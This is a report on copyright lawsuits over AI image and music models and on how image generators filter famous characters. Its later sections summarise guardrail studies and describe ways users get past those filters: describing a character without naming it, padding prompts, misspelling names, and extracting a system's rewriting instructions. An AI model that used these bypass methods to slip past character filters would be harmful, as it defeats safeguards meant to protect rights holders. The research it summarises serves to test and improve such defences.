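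In December 2025 the same judge let Getty appeal. She called the question "both novel and important" and said no court had considered it before (High Court of Justice, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). Getty argues that an infringing copy doesn't require an actual copy, Tobitt (2025) reported in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*. The Court of Appeal took up the case in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

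The appeal matters most for companies that train abroad. Under the 2025 ruling, they can train outside Britain without being subject to UK copyright law, according to the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026). If Getty wins, a model trained overseas on unlicensed pictures could be an infringing copy when someone downloads it in Britain, even if it memorised none of them.

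A company could probably still avoid this by keeping the weights on foreign servers and sending only finished pictures to British users, since nobody would be importing the model. The appeal also would not decide whether training in Britain needs a licence. Getty had abandoned that claim, and the trial judge insisted on recording this in her order so that nobody could later suggest she had ruled on it.

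Getty is also suing Stability in the US, where it moved its case from Delaware to California in August 2025. According to Travers Smith, Getty plans to use the British findings of fact in the US case, including the finding about its pictures in the training data. The US case was still under way in December 2025.

### The Munich rulings on lyrics and songs

A week after the British ruling, the Munich Regional Court held that a model can contain copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had produced in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts and that users are responsible for what they ask for.

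The judges compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers and found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. They concluded that the model's weights contained the lyrics, and that this was a reproduction under copyright law even though the model represented the words as probabilities. They refused to apply the EU's text and data mining exception because, in their view, keeping whole lyrics in a model is not analysis. At the time of the ruling, OpenAI could still appeal.

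The same court applied this reasoning to music on 31 July 2026, when it ruled against the American song generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file and found that Suno had infringed copyright by copying songs for training in the US, by memorising them in the model in Germany, by offering the model to the public, and through its outputs. Suno must pay damages, according to *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026). The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that the court also barred Suno from producing songs that closely imitate the six in the case.

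The Freelance describes the Suno ruling as directly contradicting the British one. The rulings differ at least as much because of the evidence as because of the law. GEMA could show that the model reproduced the songs, while Getty had agreed that Stable Diffusion contained none of its photographs. The results might be reversed if a British claimant had extracted pictures from the model and a German claimant had no such evidence.

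A Munich court found that Suno infringed copyright when it copied songs in America to train its model. German law on collecting societies allowed GEMA to bring the whole case in Munich, and the judges applied US law to the American copying, spending about 30 pages on fair use. They also found that Suno had no lawful access to the songs, because it had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions. A company that trains abroad can no longer assume that a European court will ignore the training. But an American court doesn't have to follow a German reading of fair use, and an illustrator who sues alone may not be able to use a rule for collecting societies.

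### Andersen v. Stability AI

The leading American case about the weights of image models began in January 2023, when the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and two other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt. They later added Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the claims in October 2023 and told the artists to clarify their claim that Stable Diffusion contained "compressed copies" of their pictures.

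The artists' new complaint quoted Stability's chief executive as saying that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. This can't be literally true, because it implies a compression ratio of 50,000 to 1, thousands of times what a JPEG achieves. But it was a useful admission for the artists, who also cited research on extracting training images from models.

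In August 2024, Orrick allowed the copyright claims to proceed, including the theory that distributing Stable Diffusion means distributing copies of the artists' works. At that stage, he didn't consider it an obstacle that a model might hold the works as mathematical representations. He had to assume that the complaint's factual claims were true, so he didn't find that the weights contain any picture by Andersen or the other artists.

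The artists will have to prove that the models contain copies. The motions that Cleary Gottlieb expected in 2026 are now due in June 2027, with a hearing on 29 September 2027 and no trial date, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). Judge Orrick wrote that he didn't expect to grant any more delays. The copyright claims against all four companies are still pending.

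At the same hearing, Orrick will consider whether the artists can represent a larger class, and he may decide differently on each of their two main theories. A company copies every picture in its training set, so the artists can make one argument about training for the whole class. But memorisation varies from picture to picture, and the companies will probably argue that each artist has to show that the model reproduces her own work.

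## When a generated character infringes, and who is liable

A film studio that sues over generated pictures of its characters can show the court a picture the model produced and compare it with the character, without having to prove that the model's weights contain copies. The case then depends on whether copyright protects the character apart from any one drawing of it, and on whether the AI company or the user made the copy.

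### What makes a character protectable

The Ninth Circuit set out its test in *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015). Mark Towle built and sold full-size replicas of the Batmobile, and the publisher of the Batman comics sued him. Under the court's test, copyright protects a character that meets three conditions:

1. It has physical as well as conceptual qualities, such as a look and a personality.
2. Its traits are consistent enough that people recognise it as the same character wherever it appears, even if its exact appearance varies.
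3. It is especially distinctive and has some unique elements of expression. A stock figure, such as a magician in the usual costume, doesn't qualify.

The Batmobile passed the test because comics, television and film had all shown it as a high-tech crime-fighting car with bat-like features. Ten years later the same court held that "Eleanor", the name of the Mustangs in *Gone in 60 Seconds* and related films, was not a character, because the cars had no personality and their colour and condition changed from film to film. Disney benefited from the same test in 2020, when the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim that *Inside Out* copied the Moodsters, five colour-coded characters who each stood for an emotion, partly because the Moodsters' appearance had changed so much between versions.

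The orange robot would probably pass if it had the same cracked dome, red scarf and timid manner throughout a film. If it had appeared on only one poster, the studio would struggle to show consistent traits. The studio could still sue over a close copy of the poster, but it would have a weaker claim over an image of the robot in a new pose.

Copyright does not protect style alone, because style is a way of making pictures and copyright covers only the resulting work. The line between style and expression is not always clear, however. In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987), a New York judge called style "one ingredient" of expression when he held that a film poster infringed a *New Yorker* cover. The poster also copied specific buildings and details from the cover, and a court would look for copied details like these in a generated picture.

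### The Snoopy problem

In 2023, Matthew Sag, the law professor who defends training as fair use, named the particular difficulty that characters pose for image models the "Snoopy problem". He argued that the more abstractly copyright protects a work, the more likely a model is to copy it.

The training procedure explains why. Pictures captioned "Snoopy" may show him on his doghouse, on a mug, as a parade balloon or in a fan's pencil sketch. Because the poses and backgrounds differ, memorising one picture does little to reduce the model's error on the others. His white body, black ears and round nose appear in nearly all of them, so linking these features to his name reduces the model's error across the pictures. These recurring features are also the consistent, identifiable traits that courts look for under the *Towle* test.

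Copyright protects a photograph of a beach mainly against close copies, so a model usually has to memorise the photograph to infringe. But a model can infringe copyright in a character just by learning what the character looks like. It can draw Snoopy on a surfboard without copying any one training picture, so a test for memorised images would find no match.

A developer can point out that the model learned "Snoopy" in the same way it learned "beagle", but the law treats them differently because nobody owns the general appearance of a beagle. A human illustrator who had read hundreds of *Peanuts* strips and then drew Snoopy from memory would also be copying, even in a new pose. Under US law, a person can infringe copyright without intending to.

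### The studios' case against Midjourney

The first large test of these ideas began in June 2025, when Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in Los Angeles. Their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) called Midjourney's image generator a "virtual vending machine" for copies of their characters, and sought damages and an order stopping the infringement. Midjourney then charged subscribers between $10 and $120 a month and had reportedly earned $300 million in 2024.

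Many pages of the complaint show a prompt, the picture Midjourney returned and an official image of the character. "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" produced Yoda, and "Homer Simpson, animated" produced Homer Simpson. The studios described the characters as having "expressive conceptual and physical qualities", a phrase close to the wording of the *Towle* test. The Center for Art Law notes that pictures are easier to compare side by side than text or music, and that courts are much more familiar with the law of substantial similarity than with AI training.

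Some of the prompts named no character. The studios reported that "Superhero fight scene" produced Spider-Man. They also cited tests by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen, who got pictures of Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa from *Frozen* by typing only "screencap", and characters from *Toy Story* by typing "animated toys". These examples matter for liability because a user who never asked for Spider-Man can hardly have chosen to copy him. They don't show how often this happens, since the studios picked which results to include.

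Midjourney already refused prompts for nudity and some kinds of violence. The studios also argued that it could have blocked their characters in a similar way, by rejecting prompts or checking pictures before showing them. Both studios had written to Midjourney before suing, and Midjourney later admitted that it hadn't responded before the suit and that it had no measures specific to their works.

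Warner Bros. sued Midjourney separately in September 2025 over characters including Batman, Bugs Bunny and Scooby-Doo. As in the first suit, some of the prompts didn't name a character. "Classic comic book superhero battle" produced Warner Bros. superheroes, according to IPWatchdog's *Warner Bros. Complaint Alleges Midjourney’s Copyright Infringement is ‘Systematic’ and ‘Willful’* (2025). Warner Bros. also alleged that Midjourney had once stopped subscribers from making videos out of many infringing images, then lifted the block in August 2025 and called the change an "improvement" (Cyprus Mail's *Warner Bros sues Midjourney over AI use of copyrighted characters* (2025)). That allegation could help it prove wilful infringement. In November 2025, Judge John Kronstadt approved the parties' agreement to combine the two suits, according to PacerMonitor's *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v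 Midjourney, Inc*.

### Midjourney's defence

In its answer to the first suit, Midjourney (2025) defended training as transformative fair use, citing the *Bartz* and *Kadrey* rulings. It also said that only a small fraction of its billions of training images might contain frames from the studios' films. The two rulings are less useful for defending its outputs, because neither case involved substantial copies reaching users.

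Midjourney called its service "an instrument for user expression". It said users direct the pictures, often through many rounds of changes, and that its terms forbid them to infringe. The company also said it can't know whether a picture infringes without a notice from the copyright owner and information about how the user will use the picture. It listed fan art, experimentation and social criticism as legitimate reasons to draw a famous character.

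Midjourney also relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which protects online services from damages over material their users store there if the services meet conditions such as removing it after a notice. It complained that the studios had never sent the web addresses of particular pictures. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) disagreed about whether this protection should apply. One, Robert Rosenberg, pointed out that Midjourney creates the pictures, whereas YouTube doesn't create the videos its users post. The DMCA defence seems more plausible for displaying pictures on Midjourney's public "Explore" page than for generating them.

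Midjourney accused the studios of "unclean hands", a defence against plaintiffs who have behaved improperly in the same matter. It said that many dozens of its subscribers had studio email addresses, and that it believed the studios were also training models on other people's works.

### The fight over evidence

Midjourney asked the court to make the studios hand over records of their AI use and every prompt they had tried while preparing the complaints. On 15 June 2026 the magistrate judge granted a small part of the request for AI-use records and refused the request for prompts. Harvard professor Rebecca Tushnet describes the ruling in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026).

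The studios have to produce records, including those of training datasets, about generative AI that they use or develop to make pictures and videos for consumers featuring the characters in the case. They don't have to produce records about tools for other purposes. The judge thought the records might be relevant to market harm and industry custom, but he rejected the argument that the studios' use of AI shows that Midjourney's use is transformative. He reasoned that the first fair use factor concerns what the defendant did with the works, and that other people's similar conduct is no defence.

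The judge let the studios keep their unused prompts secret because lawyers' preparations for a lawsuit are protected from disclosure. The studios need to provide only the prompts that produced the pictures in their complaints and the other pictures Midjourney returned with them. Tushnet objects that this makes it harder to find out how difficult it was to get an infringing picture. Getting Spider-Man from "Superhero fight scene" is strong evidence against Midjourney if the studios' lawyers needed two attempts, but weak evidence if they needed two thousand.

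The ruling does less damage to Midjourney than it appears to. The company can search its own records for the studios' prompts. The judge also noted that the case involves tens of millions of subscriber prompts associated with the studios' works, and that the two sides were finalising a method for sampling them. A random sample of real use would be better evidence than prompts written by either side's lawyers.

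Midjourney asked Judge Kronstadt on 29 June to review the ruling. It argued that if the studios scrape the internet to train their own models, this is "powerful evidence" that the industry considers such training fair (Grant, *Midjourney strikes back*, 2026). The parties finished briefing the request in July (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case*, 2026).

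The studios have obtained much more from Midjourney. On 29 September 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved an agreement requiring the company to copy all the pictures and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. The copy must include captions, and a named person must swear that nothing is missing (PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026)). The studios will be able to count how many training pictures show each character and how many came from their own films, which is direct evidence of a kind few copyright owners have had about a commercial image generator.

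By mid-October 2026 the court had not decided whether Midjourney infringed or whether its training was fair use. A narrower motion about secondary liability was also pending.

### Who makes the picture

Direct liability is for one's own copying, and secondary liability is for infringement by someone else. The studios mainly allege that Midjourney itself copies the characters. They added the secondary claim in case the court decides that the subscribers do the copying.

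US courts generally hold a company directly liable for a copy only if it did something beyond running an automatic system to cause that particular copy. A shop that lets customers use a photocopier normally isn't the one copying. In 2008 the Second Circuit applied this idea to a cable company's remote video recorder and held that the customer who pressed "record" made the copy. The Ninth Circuit asks whether the company selected the material, instigated the copying or exercised control beyond the general operation of its service.

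An image generator fits neither example well. The photocopier's customer brings the original and the television viewer picks a programme, but a Midjourney user may supply only the word "Yoda". The model supplies the ears, the robe and the face, and Midjourney chose what to train it on. The studios call this choice Midjourney's own "affirmative conduct" to try to satisfy the Ninth Circuit's test. Midjourney can answer that choosing billions of pictures in bulk isn't the same as selecting Yoda.

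The facts of each picture could change the result:

| How the picture came about | Who more plausibly made the copy |
|---|---|
| The user uploads a still of Yoda and asks for a variation | The user |
| The user types "Yoda with lightsaber" | Disputed |
| The user types "screencap" and gets Elsa | Midjourney |
| Midjourney displays the finished picture on its public page | Midjourney, unless the DMCA protects it |

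The user and the company could both be liable for the same picture. In 2024, a court in Guangzhou, China, held a service directly liable for generating pictures of the superhero Ultraman at users' request, but American judges don't have to follow that ruling.

### Secondary liability after Cox v. Sony

Secondary liability has two main forms. Vicarious liability applies to a company that can control someone else's infringement and profits directly from it, even if it doesn't know about the infringement. Contributory liability applies to a company that intends its product to be used to infringe. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court made contributory liability much harder to prove.

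Over about two years, a monitoring firm hired by Sony sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who seemed to be sharing pirated music, and a jury awarded the music companies $1 billion (Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026)). The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices, and the other two agreed with the result but not his reasoning (Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026)).

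Thomas held that a service provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can show this intent by proving that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service "tailored to infringement", as Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains. A provider isn't liable just because it continues to serve customers it knows are infringing. Cox had neither encouraged piracy nor built its service for it.

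In July 2026, Midjourney relied on *Cox* to ask for judgment on the contributory claim. It argued that the studios hadn't alleged inducement, which requires affirmative encouragement to infringe (MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026)). The studios replied in August that Midjourney was misreading *Cox*, which they said still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*).

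The studios probably can't show that Midjourney's service is tailored to infringement. People use it for book covers and set designs, and some of the studios' own staff appear to subscribe. The studios have a better chance with inducement, which the Supreme Court explained in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Grokster distributed file-sharing software and tried to attract former users of Napster, a music-sharing service that courts had shut down. The Court treated that effort as evidence that Grokster wanted its users to infringe. It also said that a failure to filter can support other evidence of intent but can't prove intent by itself if the product also has substantial lawful uses.

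That rule weakens the studios' argument about nudity and violence filters, at least for inducement. Midjourney's refusal to block characters shows that it could have done more, but the studios must also show that it encouraged infringement. Their best evidence is the Explore page, where they say Midjourney selects pictures of their characters and shows the prompts behind them so that other subscribers can make similar ones. Midjourney denies encouraging anyone, and a judge could see the page as an ordinary gallery. The Warner Bros. allegation that Midjourney lifted a video block would matter more if internal messages showed that it did so to attract people who wanted famous characters.

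The evidence of encouragement is more obvious in the case against the Chinese company MiniMax, which Disney and Universal sued in September 2025 over its video generator, Hailuo AI. According to Bloomberg Government, they accused MiniMax of using the slogan "a Hollywood studio in your pocket" to advertise the product's ability to copy famous characters. The slogan alone could mean only that the software makes films cheaply. Advertisements that show the studios' characters would be much stronger evidence that MiniMax encouraged copying.

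Other courts have begun to apply *Cox* to AI companies. In August 2026, Judge Stein refused to let The New York Times and the Daily News add new contributory claims against Microsoft, after news publishers had abandoned earlier ones that *Cox* ruled out (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026)). A similar claim against NVIDIA survived an early motion, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*. The plaintiffs alleged that NVIDIA's toolkit for building language models included scripts that downloaded a dataset containing pirated books. Unlike a general toolkit, a script that fetches one particular infringing collection does not resemble Cox's internet service.

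A win for Midjourney on this motion would leave most of the case intact. *Cox* doesn't cover direct infringement, and vicarious liability wasn't before the Supreme Court because a lower court had already ruled for Cox on that claim. Midjourney has admitted that it has the right and ability to moderate prompts, which helps the studios prove the control part of a vicarious claim. They would still have to prove that the characters draw subscribers, which Midjourney denies.

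### Whether the user's purpose matters

The same picture of Darth Vader could be used in an advertisement, a joke about a politician or a child's birthday card. Fair use depends on how the picture is used, so some of these uses may be lawful and others not.

Parody has the best chance of being fair use. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, the Supreme Court accepted that a parody may borrow from a work to comment on it, but the comment has to concern the original at least in part. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit rejected a fair use defence for a book that combined *Star Trek* with the drawings and rhymes of Dr. Seuss, because the book used Seuss's work without commenting on it. Many pictures that Midjourney users share would have the same problem. *Scooby-Doo and the Case of Stolen IP* mentions one of Batman with R2-D2 on a *Star Wars* planet.

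US law has no general exception for private copying, but the Supreme Court held in the Betamax case, *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), that recording a television programme at home to watch later was fair use. A parent who prints one picture of Elsa for a bedroom wall could make a similar argument, although the picture replaces a poster that Disney sells. The argument is weaker if anyone can see the picture, and Midjourney's terms make prompts and pictures public by default.

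A draft may infringe too, although Randall McCarthy, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, says that nobody is "guilty of infringement before you're done painting". In *Sega v. Accolade*, the Ninth Circuit held that an intermediate copy can infringe even if the final product contains none of the original. The court excused Accolade's copying as fair use because the company had to copy the program to reach its unprotected parts. A designer who generates Shrek to test a colour scheme and then draws a different ogre would also need to rely on fair use.

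A user's good purpose may not protect the company. In 1996 the Sixth Circuit held that a commercial copy shop couldn't defend its course packs by pointing to the students' educational use, because the shop copied for profit. If a court finds that Midjourney makes the pictures, it could likewise focus on Midjourney's purpose of selling subscriptions. The parody would then be fair use for the person who shares it but not necessarily for the company that generated it.

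If the users make the pictures, their purposes matter much more, because a company can't be secondarily liable unless somebody else infringed. In March 2025 a judge dismissed music publishers' secondary liability claims against Anthropic because the publishers had alleged only that unidentified users might ask for lyrics, but the judge allowed them to try again (Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025)). The studios can point to actual pictures on the Explore page, but the page doesn't show why each subscriber made them. A sample of tens of millions of prompts would show how often people asked for Darth Vader, but it would show much less about how they used the pictures.

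## How image generators block protected characters

Most companies that sell image generators block some requests for famous characters, but their filters miss many others. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in March 2026 with 1,809 prompts about 201 fictional characters, celebrities and company logos. Every model produced recognisable images of them, in 14% to 49% of attempts.

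A third of the prompts named their subject, and the rest only described it or listed keywords. A vision model, which answers questions about pictures, then judged whether each result contained a recognisable character, person or logo. The table shows nine of the 14 models. Its last two columns cover only superheroes and villains that the prompt described in about 60 words without naming them:

| Model | All prompts: refused | All prompts: recognisable | Unnamed superheroes: refused | Unnamed superheroes: recognisable |
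|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan Image G2 (Amazon) | 50% | 17% | 66% | 17% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 37% | 14% | 40% | 14% |
| Gen-4 Image (Runway) | 31% | 19% | 18% | 43% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 16% | 40% | 37% | 29% |
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 11% | 18% | 22% | 39% |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 11% | 45% | 12% | 52% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 6% | 44% | 8% | 58% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (Stability AI) | 1% | 41% | 0% | 56% |
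| FLUX.1-dev (open weights) | 0% | 34% | 0% | 59% |

Runway's model refused nearly every prompt that named a character or celebrity. It still drew a recognisable character for 43% of the superhero descriptions, so its filter probably relies mainly on names. Amazon's models also refused many descriptions. The three open-weight models, which the researchers ran on their own computers, refused nothing.

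These rates are rough. The vision model agreed with human labels on only 67.7% of a separate set of 14,809 pictures, mostly because it reported characters, people or logos too often. It probably made this error less often in the main test, since it found somebody or something recognisable in only about 8% of attempts that described a celebrity. Hoag and most of the other researchers work for Sony AI, whose parent company owns film and game characters, so their employer has an interest in the result. The researchers stress that "recognisable" is not a legal finding of infringement.

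Image generators still need filters even when their training data is chosen carefully. When Alkhatib and colleagues tested CommonCanvas, which was trained only on Creative Commons photographs, it generated recognisable versions of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man.

### Checking the prompt

The simplest filter is a blocklist. Software compares the prompt with a list of character names and refuses the request if it finds a match. This costs almost nothing, and the company can add a name on the day a studio complains. But the filter checks only for names, so it would refuse a request for a birthday card for a dog called Pikachu. It would also allow a prompt that describes a protected character without naming it, such as an orange robot with a cracked dome and a red scarf.

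A language model can catch some of these descriptions. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, tried two methods on 200 descriptions of copyrighted characters and 200 ordinary prompts:

- They asked a language model whether each prompt resembled a copyrighted character. It caught 93.7% of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the ordinary prompts.
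- They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the embeddings of stored character descriptions. This caught 91.3% and wrongly flagged 4.4%.

Newer classifiers have done better, but on an easier task. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Alibaba, tested filters for five characters: Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob SquarePants. Its prompt classifiers caught 96.5% to 99.9% of the requests that led to pictures of these characters. The task was easier because the prompts named the characters and the classifiers had to recognise only five of them, far fewer than a filter covering every film studio's catalogue would.

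Once a system has recognised a character in a prompt, it can refuse the request or rewrite it. OpenAI used rewriting in DALL·E 3, where a language model turned the user's words into a longer prompt before the image model received them. Luxi He and colleagues adapted instructions that users had extracted from that system, which told the language model to describe a different character, for example by changing the colour or hairstyle. A request for a protected orange robot might become a request for a tall green robot with a square head. The user still gets a robot, which is enough if they only wanted a friendly one for a poster.

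### Steering away from a character

A company can also intervene while the model is generating the picture. In each round of noise removal, most diffusion systems run the model twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerate the difference between the two results. If e(·) is the model's estimate of the noise for a given text, the system uses:

guided estimate = e(empty) + s × (e(prompt) − e(empty))

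The higher the guidance scale, s, the more closely the picture follows the prompt. At s = 1, the empty prompt cancels out and the system uses the model's ordinary estimate. Alkhatib and colleagues used scales of 10 to 20 for their CommonCanvas pictures, which would amplify even a weak association between a name and a character.

A negative prompt is a text that describes what the picture should not contain. It takes the place of the empty prompt:

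guided estimate = e(negative) + s × (e(prompt) − e(negative))

Suppose that at one point in the picture the estimate is 0.5 with the prompt and 0.3 with the negative prompt. With s = 3, the guided estimate is 0.3 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.9, which is past the prompt's own estimate in the direction away from the negative prompt. Over a few dozen rounds, this pushes the picture away from the unwanted character.

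A negative prompt fails when it matches the user's prompt. If the user types "Snoopy" and the company uses "Snoopy" as the negative prompt, the two estimates in the formula are identical and their difference is zero. The guided estimate is then e("Snoopy"), so the model still draws Snoopy, only with less emphasis. A negative prompt therefore works better after a rewrite has removed the name from the user's prompt. The company also has to know which character to exclude. Some fast image models run without guidance, so they can't use negative prompts.

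*InGuard* describes software that steers image generators differently, by changing the numbers that represent the prompt to remove the part that points towards the character. Across five open-weight models, this turned 30% to 68% of unsafe pictures into safe ones, but those figures also include pornography and gore. The software handles only one controlled character per prompt, so a prompt for a scene with both Elsa and SpongeBob could get past it.

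The same system checks the picture about halfway through generation. A noisy picture is z = a·x + b·n, where x is the clean picture and n is the noise. The software puts the model's estimate of the noise into x = (z − b·n)/a to get a rough preview. The models in the study use a variant of this formula. A classifier examines the preview and stops generation if it finds a controlled character. This check was almost as accurate as checking the finished picture, and it saved at least half of the rounds on each request it stopped.

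### The fifty-character test of 2024

In January 2024, Marcus and Southen published *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, which included pictures of famous characters generated by Midjourney and DALL·E 3. Disney and Universal cite their tests in their lawsuit against Midjourney. The article showed that generic prompts could produce such characters but did not measure how often. Luxi He and colleagues published a systematic measurement in June 2024.

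Researchers chose 50 popular characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Batman, Elsa, Mario, Pikachu and Yoda, and tested five image models and one video model. They used GPT-4V, an OpenAI vision model, to check whether each picture contained a copyrighted character. Its answers matched the majority of six human judges on 82.5% of 200 sample pictures. The researchers also scored whether each picture kept the general subject of the request, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. Without this second score, a filter that returned random pictures would have appeared to work perfectly.

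Most of the results come from an open model called Playground v2.5. When the prompt was just the character's name, it drew about 30 of the 50 characters. From 60-word descriptions that left the name out, it drew 48% of the characters in one set of runs and 42% in another. The researchers also prompted it with the words that appeared most often alongside each name in LAION's image captions. With five of these words it drew about 20 characters, and with 20 words it drew more than it did from the full descriptions. For a few characters, two ordinary words were enough, so a user could easily get one by accident.

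The researchers then tested rewriting and negative prompts. Here the negative prompt contained the character's name and ten associated keywords:

| Prompt | Characters drawn without a negative prompt | Characters drawn with a negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Character's name | 30 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| Rewritten prompt | 14 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

Rewriting the prompt halved the number of protected characters generated, and adding a negative prompt removed most of the rest. The pictures still matched the general subject of the request, scoring 0.81, compared with 0.75 before any filtering. The two methods together left two to five characters out of 50 on the other three open image models, and 11 on the video model.

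Rewriting often failed because the new prompt kept too many of the details that identify the character. A language model tends to keep these details when it tries to stay close to the user's request. Rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained more of the keywords associated with it (0.67 on average) than those that did not (0.39).

The result of four in 50 is probably better than a company would achieve in practice, because the researchers told the system which character to exclude, whereas a real system has to identify the character from the prompt. When the user's prompt was a description and the negative prompt contained only the character's name, the number of characters generated fell from 21 to about 10. DALL·E 3 didn't allow the researchers to add negative prompts.

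*Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found higher rates, using six very famous characters and five human judges. Prompts that described a character without naming it produced that character in 35% to 83% of pictures from DALL·E 3 on the ChatGPT website, and in 86% to 100% of pictures from Midjourney. The researchers had asked a language model for prompts that would produce something similar to each character, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary users get these characters.

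### Checking uploads and finished pictures

A prompt check can't catch a character that the user didn't ask for. OpenAI had the same problem with public figures while testing DALL·E 3. An early version sometimes drew them when the user hadn't named them, so the company extended its blocklist and added an output filter, a check that blocks, changes or labels a model's output before the user receives it.

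One kind of output filter compares the finished picture with reference images of protected characters. The software converts each picture into an embedding and computes the cosine similarity, the same measure that LAION used to match captions with pictures. If p is the embedding of the new picture and r is the embedding of a reference image, then:

similarity = (p · r) / (|p| × |r|)

The filter blocks a picture if the picture's highest similarity to any reference image reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose the film studio supplies 20 images of its orange robot and the company sets the threshold at 0.80. A picture of the robot on a beach might score 0.88, and the filter would block it. Another designer's round orange robot might score 0.82, and the filter would block that too. A picture of the studio's robot from behind might score 0.74 and get through. With a lower threshold, the filter would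 block the third picture, but also more robots that the studio doesn't own.

Wang and colleagues define an image as infringing when its distance from the reference images falls below a threshold, but they relied on human judges to measure that distance. A court would also look at which features the images share and whether copyright protects them, and a single similarity score can't show that.

The other kind of output filter uses a vision model to check whether the picture contains a protected character. It needs no reference images and can recognise a character in a new pose or drawing style, but its accuracy depends on how the company words the question. GPT-4V was right 82.5% of the time when He and colleagues asked whether a picture contained any copyrighted character, but 69% of the time when they named the character in the question. A vision model can also recognise only the characters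 it has learned, so the filter is less likely to protect an illustrator's little-known robot than Mickey Mouse.

Uploaded pictures need their own check, because a user can upload a studio's poster with the words "make it night-time", which no prompt filter would flag. The company can run the same comparison or vision model on the upload before generation starts. It can also ask users to vouch for what they upload, though this doesn't stop users who are willing to lie. OpenAI's video service Sora required people who uploaded pictures of real people to confirm that they had those people's consent and the right to upload the material, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*.

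### What companies disclose

OpenAI publishes more about its filtering layers than its competitors do. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a language model that checks each request before generation, and a second model that examines the prompt, any uploaded pictures and the finished image. The *Sora 2 System Card* describes additional checks for video, on individual frames and audio transcripts.

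OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, the previous version, also reports how much each layer contributes. In a test, prompts designed to break the model's rules produced 685 forbidden pictures. The image check caught 87.3% of these, the prompt check caught 77.2%, and together they caught 96.1%. That is close to the 97% or so expected if the two checks made mistakes independently, so they mostly missed different pictures. In the slower "thinking" mode the combined rate was only 87.5%, but the model produced far fewer forbidden pictures.

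None of these figures measures how well OpenAI blocks characters, because the tests cover subjects such as sexual content and violence. Neither system card gives results for copyright. The results may not carry over to characters, because a classifier can learn once what blood looks like but would have to keep learning new characters, which appear every week.

Other companies disclose less. Hoag and colleagues cite Google guidelines that describe checking prompts and finished pictures for celebrities. Their results suggest that Google also filters superheroes, the only category in which Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 refused more than 5% of prompts. Software that uses these companies' models usually receives an error code for "content filtered", which doesn't show which layer blocked the request or why.

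### How users get around filters

Leaving out the name is the most effective method that Hoag and colleagues measured for getting past the filters. On average, the 14 models refused 7% to 8% of the prompts that described their subject without naming it, and 27% to 28% of these prompts produced a recognisable image of the subject. Prompts that gave the name did so about half the time, but that average includes models with almost no filter. On the three strictest models, naming the subject did not make a recognisable image more likely.

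Adding a long description to a named prompt left the number of refusals about the same on those three models. Misspelling a name may get past a blocklist, but it also made older image models less likely to draw the character. When He and colleagues changed one random letter in each name, Playground v2.5 drew only eight of the 50 characters, and with three changed letters it drew one. Newer generators that use a language model to interpret the prompt may handle misspellings better.

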